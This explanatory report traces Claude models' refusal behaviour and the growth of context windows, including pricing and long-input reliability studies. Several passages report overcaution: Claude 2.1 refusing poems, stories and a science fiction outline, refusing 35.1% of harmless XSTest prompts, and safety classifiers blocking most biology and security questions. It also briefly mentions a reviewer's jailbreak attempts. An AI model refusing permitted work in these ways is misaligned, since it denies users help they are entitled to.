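The Claude 3 results, by comparison, show a gain in knowledge. On questions that required several facts about one topic, Claude 3 Opus answered 62.8% correctly, against 43.8% for Claude 2.1, and gave about half as many wrong answers. Declining more often can't explain both changes. On a set of 100 obscure questions, Opus got 46.5% right, almost twice Claude 2.1's score, although Anthropic had chosen those questions to draw dubious answers from the Claude 2 family. Anthropic also kept about 60 easier questions to check that its models weren't declining too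 much. All the models got nearly perfect scores, so Claude 2.1 was evidently still willing to answer questions about plain facts, such as who created Esperanto.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Users complained mainly about Claude 2 refusing requests, rather than about it saying it didn't know something. In the week of the launch, Gizmodo's reviewer found that it refused to write a poem, a fictional story or a news article. It also refused to make up bullying nicknames, as Anthropic presumably intended. The reviewer concluded that Anthropic had limited Claude's harms partly by restricting what it would do.

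This was one person's session, and parts of it are hard to reconcile with the announcement, in which Anthropic advertised stories of up to a few thousand tokens. The reviewer had also tried some well-known tricks to make Claude ignore its restrictions. If those were in the same conversation, they would still have been in the context window when the reviewer asked for a poem, and may have made Claude more cautious.

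Anthropic's own later measurements, however, leave little doubt that over-refusal was a real problem. For the Claude 3 model card, Anthropic used about two hundred prompts from XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Claude 2.1 refused 35.1% of them, or roughly 70, and Claude 3 Opus refused 9%. The smaller Claude 3 models refused more than Opus.

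The 35.1% is Claude 2.1's refusal rate on harmless prompts written to look dangerous. Most everyday requests don't look dangerous, so the figure doesn't show how often it refused ordinary users. But people who write crime novels, study disease or look after computer networks routinely ask such questions. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude 2.1 refused on ethical grounds to help with a science fiction novel, while Opus provided an outline.

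Anthropic also tested the models on real conversations between users and chatbots, divided into toxic and non-toxic ones. A good model should refuse often in the toxic conversations and rarely in the others. The company said that the Claude 3 models were much better than the Claude 2 models at distinguishing the two. This matters more than the XSTest figure alone, because any model can refuse fewer harmless requests by refusing less of everything.

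### Refusals and honesty in current models

By 2026, Claude models rarely refused harmless requests in Anthropic's tests. *Section 8*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives refusal rates on harmless requests of 0.06% for that model, 0.41% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's rate as among the lowest of any recent model. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused one of 300 legitimate requests about elections (0.33%). These tests use different prompts from XSTest, so their results can't be compared directly with the earlier 35.1%, but the refusal rate has almost certainly fallen.

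Balancing helpfulness with refusals is still difficult. Mythos Preview had the lowest refusal rate of the three models in those notes, but it failed on more than a quarter of the harmful requests about illegal drugs, while Opus 4.6 failed on fewer than 5%. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more legitimate ones. Haiku 5.5 improved on both. It refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of the permitted security work, up from 88.7%.

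For the most capable models, many refusals now come from separate filters, called classifiers, that screen for risky biology and cybersecurity content. When a filter blocked Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, that it had reduced false alarms but would still block some harmless uses to keep a margin of safety. A biologist could therefore still get more refusals than the figures for the model alone suggest.

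Anthropic still counts right answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance separately. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error.

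## Competition over context length, and how well longer windows work

When Claude got its 100,000-token window in May 2023, OpenAI's largest was 32,000. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March with a limit of 8,000 tokens. *32K of Context in Your Pocket* (Pike, 2023) describes the trial of a larger version, which OpenAI had demonstrated on long documents such as the US tax code. Less than a year later, Google was previewing a model with a million-token window. Willison's *20 posts tagged “long-context”* covers many of the later releases as they happened.

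| Date | Model | Window (tokens) | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,000 | 32,000 in a trial |
| 5 May 2023 | MPT-7B-StoryWriter | 65,000 | Free download |
| 11 May 2023 | Claude | 100,000 | Business customers |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 | Preview for paying developers |
| 21 November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | API and paying subscribers |
| 15 February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 | 1,000,000 | Limited preview; 128,000 for general release |
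| March 2024 | Claude 3 | 200,000 | General; the models could take 1,000,000 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1,047,576 | API |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 (claimed) | Free download |
| 12 August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,000,000 | Public beta |
| 13 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000,000 | General |

### Whether Claude started a race

MosaicML went well beyond GPT-4's context length before Anthropic did. MosaicML's *MPT-7B-StoryWriter-65k+* (2023) is dated six days before Anthropic's announcement and describes a model that anyone could download and use. StoryWriter was a small model, with 6.7 billion parameters, built to read and write fiction. *Introducing MPT-7B*, from Databricks (which later bought MosaicML), says it could handle texts of up to 84,000 tokens. MosaicML's staff gave it all of *The Great Gatsby*, which it processed in about 20 seconds, and had it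 write an epilogue. Anthropic used the same novel in its own demonstration the following week. That may have been a reply to MosaicML, but it could also have been a coincidence, since the book is famous, about the right length and out of copyright in the United States.

StoryWriter was hardly a rival to Claude as a product, but it is useful evidence of how easy it had become to lengthen a window. The base model took 9.5 days and about $200,000 of computing to train. The long-window version needed only 2,500 more training steps on long excerpts of fiction, at a small fraction of that cost. MosaicML relied on published methods, including a memory-saving way to compute attention and a technique called ALiBi. Many models of the time attached a signal to each token to mark its position, and they coped badly with positions beyond those they had seen in training. ALiBi drops that signal and lowers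 the attention score in proportion to distance:

score of token j for token i = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d − m × (i − j)

Each attention head discounts distant text at its own fixed rate, so some heads concentrate on nearby text and others reach further back. The same rule applies at any distance, which lets the model read texts longer than those it trained on. Because such methods were public, several companies could have lengthened their windows at about the same time without reacting to one another.

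Press reports such as SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT rival Anthropic's Claude can now read a novel* (2023) described longer context windows as competition, presenting Claude's 100,000-token window as a move against ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The companies' own announcements don't give competition as a motive. Anthropic wrote in May 2023 about businesses submitting hundreds of pages, and OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) described fitting more than 300 pages into one prompt.

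The order of releases fits competition between Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI may well have influenced when Anthropic released its 200,000-token window, since Claude 2.1 came out 15 days after GPT-4 Turbo had taken away what Willison called one of Claude's "key differentiators". But it can have influenced only the timing, because Anthropic had trained Claude 2 for 200,000 tokens by July 2023, four months before GPT-4 Turbo appeared. OpenAI had six months to respond to Claude's 100,000-token window, but it was already testing longer windows before Anthropic's announcement.

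Anthropic's behaviour in 2024 looks even less like a race. In March, a month after Google's preview, Anthropic reported that the Claude 3 models could take at least a million tokens. It published a curve of Claude 3 Haiku's prediction error up to that length, yet it kept the limit for ordinary customers at 200,000 for another 17 months. A company racing to offer the longest window would probably have released the longer one sooner. Anthropic didn't explain the delay, but the memory needed to serve such long prompts is a likely reason. Claude's 100,000-token window probably raised customers' expectations, but there is no good evidence that it caused rivals to lengthen theirs.

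### Why the sizes don't compare directly

The amount of text in a token varies between companies. Durner's *Claude 2.1* reported in 2023 that Anthropic's tokenizer produced 12% more tokens than OpenAI's for an EU regulation in English, and 18% more in Italian. He estimated that Claude's 100,000 tokens corresponded to perhaps 84,000 of OpenAI's, which matches his Italian result; the English result gives about 89,000. Durner described the test as a quick run that he hadn't really double-checked, and the ratio depends on the text. Anthropic counted 72,000 tokens in *The Great Gatsby*, only about 6% more than MosaicML did with a third tokenizer.

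By Durner's figures, Claude 2.1's window held 32% to 39% more text than GPT-4 Turbo's, rather than the 56% that the advertised sizes suggest. Claude 2.1 cost $8 per million prompt tokens, 20% less than GPT-4 Turbo's $10, but by the same figures it was only 5% to 10% cheaper for the same text.

Companies also count different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for a model from September 2026, but the prompt can use only 922,000 of them because the window also has to hold the reply. A model can also have a smaller window in a chat app than in the API. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of 500,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5 in chat, half its size in the API.

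### A million tokens becomes standard

Anthropic made a million-token context window available to developers in August 2025, at first only to those who had bought at least $400 of credits. In *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025), Anthropic estimated that this was enough for more than 75,000 lines of code or dozens of research papers. Prompts over 200,000 tokens cost twice as much per token, which Anthropic attributed to the extra computation. Google and OpenAI already had million-token models, and Willison described Anthropic as catching up.

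Anthropic dropped its surcharge for long prompts in March 2026, according to its announcement *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. A 900,000-token prompt cost $2.70 with Sonnet 4.6, down from $5.40 with Sonnet 4. Google and OpenAI still charged more for long prompts, starting at 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 272,000 for GPT-5.4.

Apart from outliers such as Llama 4 Scout, the largest context windows have stayed at about the size that Google previewed in early 2024. Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, has a million tokens as both its default and its maximum. The current leaders, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, probably accept about as much, since all three companies had already sold million-token models and have little reason to offer less.

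Context windows now differ more in price than in size. According to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's lowest input price doubles from $10 to $20 per million tokens for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so a full prompt of 922,000 tokens costs about $18. Fable 5.1 has the same base price and no surcharge, so a prompt with the same number of tokens costs about $9.

### How reliability changes with length

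In July 2025, Chroma carried out one of the broadest studies of long inputs, testing 18 models including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company sells a database for searching text, so it gains if customers distrust long windows, but it published its code so others can check the results.

The study mainly aimed to keep the question equally hard while adding irrelevant text. In ordinary needle tests, the question and the hidden sentence usually share words, so a model can succeed by matching them. Chroma's staff wrote two questions, one about writing advice and one about search software, and eight needles for each, ranging from close to the question's wording to only loosely related. They hid the needles in Paul Graham's essays or in scientific papers, using eight text lengths and 11 needle positions. The needle experiments and their variations came to 194,480 requests.

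The better models found even the loosely related needles in short texts, but as the texts grew, their accuracy fell faster on these than on the close matches. The needle and question stayed the same, so the added length must have caused the decline. The needle's position made no notable difference, unlike in the 2023 tests by Liu and colleagues.

Chroma then added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong, such as advice from a professor when the question asks about a classmate's advice. One distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the drop was larger in longer texts. Claude models made up answers least often, and Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 tended to respond that they could find no answer. GPT models gave confident wrong answers most often.

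In Chroma's tests, all 18 models were better at finding a stray sentence when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed a coherent essay, where one would expect it to stand out more. Chroma had no explanation for this. The result means that a test built from scrambled text may overstate how well a model reads real documents.

In the experiment closest to everyday use, models answered 306 questions about earlier conversations between a user and an assistant. Each model answered each question twice, once with the whole history, averaging about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, averaging about 300. Every model did much better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering improved results with both versions but didn't close the gap.

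The gap was largest for Claude, mainly because it declined to answer. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Sonnet 4 replied that the dates weren't in the history, although they were. Claude 2.1 had failed in much the same way in Kamradt's test.

In another experiment, models had to copy a list of 25 to 10,000 repetitions of one word, with a single different word somewhere in it. A simple program can do this without error. All the models became less accurate as the list grew, and some produced text that was nowhere in the prompt. Even the longest lists were far smaller than the models' windows. But the reply grew along with the prompt, so this result is weaker evidence than the others about how well models read long prompts.

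Some weaknesses have little to do with length. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gives a model a text and a copy with parts removed, then asks what is missing. The texts are modest: up to 1,000 lines of poetry, number sequences, and code changes of at most 200 updated lines. Willison reproduced some of the scores:

| Model | Poetry | Number sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
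| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |

The researchers hypothesize that attention is better suited to finding text that is present than text that is missing. A sentence in the prompt has keys that a query can match, but a deleted sentence has none, so the model has to check the original line by line and notice which line has no match. An ordinary file-comparison program is therefore a better first step for checking whether a clause has disappeared from a contract. The models tested are from 2025, and later ones may do better.

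Results from 2026 still show performance declining with length, though at lengths few models could handle in 2023. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on MRCR v2, in which a long conversation contains several similar requests and the model must retrieve the response to a specified one, such as the third. This is harder than a needle-in-a-haystack test because the other responses act as distractors. Aktagon's *Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 Now Feature 1M Context Window* (2026) reports that the score fell from 91.9% to 78.3% as the context grew to a million tokens. Anthropic said that 78.3% was the highest score of any frontier model at that length.

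Sonnet 4.6 scored 68.4% at a million tokens on GraphWalks, according to daily.dev. In that test, the model is given a list of connections between points in a network and must identify which points can be reached from a given start. Its results are harder to interpret because a longer prompt contains a bigger network, which makes the task itself harder. Both scores come from Anthropic, and neither test closely resembles a lawyer's or programmer's files. The scores suggest that a model with a million-token window will accept that much text but won't use all of it as reliably as a short prompt.

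### Long windows or search

The case for long windows is that a search may miss passages that the answer depends on, such as the second of two contradictory clauses 300 pages apart. Splitting the text creates a similar problem. The developers of Devin Review, a tool that checks code changes, told Anthropic that they had to break up large changes to fit a 200,000-token window, and that the tool then missed connections between files. With a million tokens, they said, they could supply the whole change and got better reviews. Such accounts are plausible, but Anthropic chose which customers to quote and gave no error rates.

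Advocates of search reply that irrelevant text makes a model's answers worse even when the prompt contains the right answer, as Chroma found. Paul Gauthier, who develops the programming assistant aider, said in January 2025 that every model seemed to get confused beyond about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens of code. Search is also cheaper. A million-token prompt to Opus 4.6 costs $5, while 5,000 well-chosen tokens cost 2.5 cents. Storing a prompt for reuse now removes much of this difference when someone asks many questions about the same text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million tokens for new text and $0.20 for stored text.

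Chroma's comparison makes search look better than it is, though, because people had already identified the right passages for the 300-token prompts, and a real search program would miss some. The study measures how much worse a model does when it has to find the relevant parts itself. Choosing between the two approaches would require testing a model on the same questions with the full text and with whatever an actual search program returned.

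Companies have offered both long windows and search. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, with its 128,000-token window, on the same day it launched a tool that searches a customer's documents and passes relevant material to the model. Steven Johnson, who worked on Google's document assistant NotebookLM, said in November 2024 that it could fit 1.5 million words in the window and effectively 25 million using "various other tricks". A long window is probably better for a case file that fits in it and whose parts relate to one another. Search is cheaper for finding single facts in a large archive and, given Chroma's results, probably more accurate if the search program is good.

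### When the work outgrows the window

Agents, models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps, combine the two approaches. They search, read what they find and search again, and every result takes up space in the window. One of Anthropic's customers said its programming agent could use more than 100,000 tokens just looking through logs, databases and source code.

When the window is nearly full, the software can ask the model to summarise the work so far and then continue from the summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic also mentions context clearing, which deletes older material from the window. Both methods can lose information that later matters. The same customer complained that after compaction "details vanish" and the debugging goes in circles.

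A summary also leaves the model with less text to keep track of. The Hacker News user who coined the phrase "context rot" in June 2025 had noticed Gemini 2.5's answers getting worse at around 100,000 tokens. To work around this, the user regularly had the model summarise the conversation and started a new one from the summary, well before the window was full.

Anthropic exaggerated in March 2026 when it claimed that million-token windows made lossy summaries and context clearing unnecessary. One of the customers it quoted had seen compactions fall by only 15%. In June, Anthropic said that Fable 5 stayed focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improved its work by using its own notes. The model's window holds one million tokens, so by the end of such a task it can reach most of the earlier text only through summaries, notes or another search.
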